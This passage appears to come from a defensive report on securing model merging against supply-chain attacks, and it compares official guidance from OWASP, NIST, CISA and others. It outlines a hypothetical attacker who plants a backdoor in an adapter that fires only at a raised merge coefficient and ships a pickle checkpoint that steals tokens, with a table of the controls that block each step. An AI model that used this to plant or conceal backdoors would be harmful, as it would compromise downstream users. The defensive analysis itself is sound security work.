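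The team must restore a version from before the first harmful change, which may be long before the alert. Suppose an attacker alters a claims record on March 3, the model trains on it on March 5, and the team gets an alert on March 20. The checkpoint from March 19 matches its recorded hash, but it already contains the backdoor. If the company keeps backups for 14 days, its oldest is from March 6, and it has no clean checkpoint left. Keeping 30 daily copies of a model with eight billion weights would take about 480 gigabytes, which is manageable. Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, advises teams to back up weights as rigorously as databases.

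### The conversion-bot scanner

In the 2025 edition of its top ten, OWASP calls for "strict monitoring and auditing practices" in collaborative model development, to prevent abuse and detect it quickly. As an example of a tool for this, it cites the HuggingFace SF_Convertbot Scanner, a script by Ross (2024).

The script is a response to HiddenLayer's attack on the Safetensors converter. Given the name of a Hugging Face account, it checks the pull requests on all the account's models and reports any that came from SFconvertbot. Ross suggests that developers use it to check their own models, and that other people use it to check models they depend on.

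The script checks who sent a pull request, and its description mentions no inspection of the weights. None of the bot's contributions is known to be malicious, so scanning every model the bot had contributed to by the time of HiddenLayer's report would have produced thousands of results without identifying an attack. The script would also miss a malicious change from any other account. It is useful for finding files to compare with their originals, but it can't prevent a change or distinguish a bad conversion from a good one.

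It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the scanner. Ross's list of published scripts gives its last activity as April 17, 2026, more than two years after the attack that prompted it. The date doesn't show what changed or whether anyone tested the script against the current hub. Ross supplies it "as is", without a warranty, which is normal for a small free tool but a weak basis for a company's monitoring.

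### The controls applied to one merge

Suppose the Dutch company merges three parts with a coefficient of 0.3 each, and one attacker made two of them. The first is the insurance-law adapter, which contains the toy backdoor. At 0.3, the backdoor scores −0.1 and doesn't fire. The second is the Dutch checkpoint, a pickle file that searches for tokens when someone loads it. The attacker hopes to use a stolen token to raise the adapter's coefficient to 0.5, where the backdoor scores +0.5 and fires.

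| Attacker's step | Relevant control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the team to merge the adapter | Access limits | Untouched, because the team chose the adapter |
| Search for tokens when someone loads the checkpoint | Isolated machine | Blocked, because the machine holds no tokens |
| Send a stolen token to an outside server | Restricted outbound connections | Blocked, and the failed attempt appears in the log |
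| Raise the coefficient to 0.5 | Protected branch | Blocked if the reviewer objects, otherwise only logged |
| Overwrite the finished model instead | Narrow token | Blocked if the token can't write to the release area |
| Release the overwritten model | Comparison with the approved hash | Revealed before release |
| Use the trigger after release | Monitoring of inputs and answers | Perhaps revealed, after the first harm |

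Each later row matters only if an earlier control failed or someone bypassed it. For example, an engineer in a hurry might load the checkpoint on the shared server, and the server might allow connections to the hub. The review is probably the weakest control in the table, so the company could also set its release program to reject any merge whose coefficients differ from those in the approved record.

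If the attacker had used RogueMerge's method instead of the toy backdoor, the adapter might well have worked at 0.3. The attacker would then have needed no token, so the access limits would have had nothing to block. To stop that attack, the company would have had to reject the adapter or find the backdoor by examining the model.

### How the official guidance compares

Among US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deals with development most directly. Its *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) extends its general framework for secure software to AI models. According to a summary titled *NIST SP 800-218A*, the document adds three tasks to that framework: monitoring development environments for suspicious activity, protecting training data, and protecting weights and configuration. Agreements between suppliers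 and buyers must also specify who is responsible for each practice, according to the summary. A company that downloads a stranger's adapter has no such agreement, so it has to carry out the practices itself.

CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) announces guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by others. According to SecurityWeek, the guidance calls for strict access controls, protection of the model's weights, monitoring of its behaviour, audits and penetration tests.

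| Guidance | Main subject | Advice most useful to a merging party |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, AI Exchange | Threats during development | Separate roles and areas, fingerprints of approved weights |
| NIST, 2024 | Developing models securely | Monitoring of the development environment |
| CISA and partners, 2024 | Running models built by others | Strict access controls and audits |
| NSA and partners, 2025 | Data for training and operation | Signed, append-only record of changes |
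| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners, updated 2026 | Suppliers and outside components | Quarantine, registry of approved versions |

The Australian guidance covers many of the same dangers as OWASP's but doesn't discuss merging, so readers would have to recognise for themselves that a contributed adapter is a third-party model. It goes further than OWASP's on infrastructure, recommending that administrators manage AI hardware over a separate network with its own logins and auditing.

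MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre relates its guidance to the ATLAS entry on AI supply chain compromise. A team can use the catalogue to find attacks it hasn't planned for, but matching a control to an entry isn't evidence that the control works.

Newer guidance addresses AI agents. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* reports that on May 1, 2026, agencies from five countries published a guide for organisations that develop or operate agents. That audience includes a merging party whose team uses a coding agent.

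### Recommendations and evidence

Most of this advice is based on experience with ordinary software, not on tests with merged models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre doesn't measure how much its recommended controls reduce attacks, and warns that the effectiveness of AI security tools "can be hard to verify". It cites surveys of AI-related data leaks, but these count victims and don't compare organisations with and without a particular control.

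Incidents provide some evidence, but only case by case. A fixed list of exact versions protected users of LiteLLM's Docker image in March, while a requirement for approval by two accounts failed in October. Figures on adoption are even scarcer. The number of Ray servers left open to the internet suggests that many users don't follow even simple advice, though some of those servers were decoys. Published incidents also make access limits look less effective than they are, because people rarely report an attack that a narrow token stops on the first day.

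In Infosecurity Magazine, Morin credits "behavioral anomaly detection at the infrastructure level" with catching the July intrusion, while Jeremy Powell of Sumo Logic stresses restricted outbound connections, divided networks and careful handling of credentials. Both points are sensible but need similar care, because both speakers work for companies that sell monitoring products. Hugging Face had also failed to act on several earlier warnings.

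### The cost to small teams and open projects

If a team of four needs a different person as author, reviewer and release manager, it can't release anything while two people are on holiday. The company could let one person fill two roles for experiments and require three people only for models it gives to customers. This is consistent with advice from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which tells organisations to set priorities according to their own risks.

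Open projects have a bigger problem with review. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) reports that by March 2026, the Transformers library was receiving more pull requests a day than people could review, most of them from AI coding agents. At 15 minutes each, even 20 pull requests a day would take five hours to review. Requiring a person to approve every change provides little protection if reviewers are overwhelmed. They will either approve changes too quickly or leave good ones waiting.

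Automatic checks could relieve some of that pressure. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers make signed claims about how they trained and released a model, and that a pipeline check these claims before using the model. This would move work from reviewers to contributors. If signing is still as rare on Hugging Face as it was in 2023, the requirement would also exclude most contributors for now. Hobbyists and small laboratories are the least likely to meet it, and their models are often the reason to merge.

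A project can keep accepting unsigned models if it opens them on an isolated machine and gives their contributors no access to anything else. Isolation and short-lived tokens take effort mainly during setup, whereas human review takes time on every change. A small team should therefore start with isolation and short-lived tokens and save careful review for the merging code, merge coefficients and releases.
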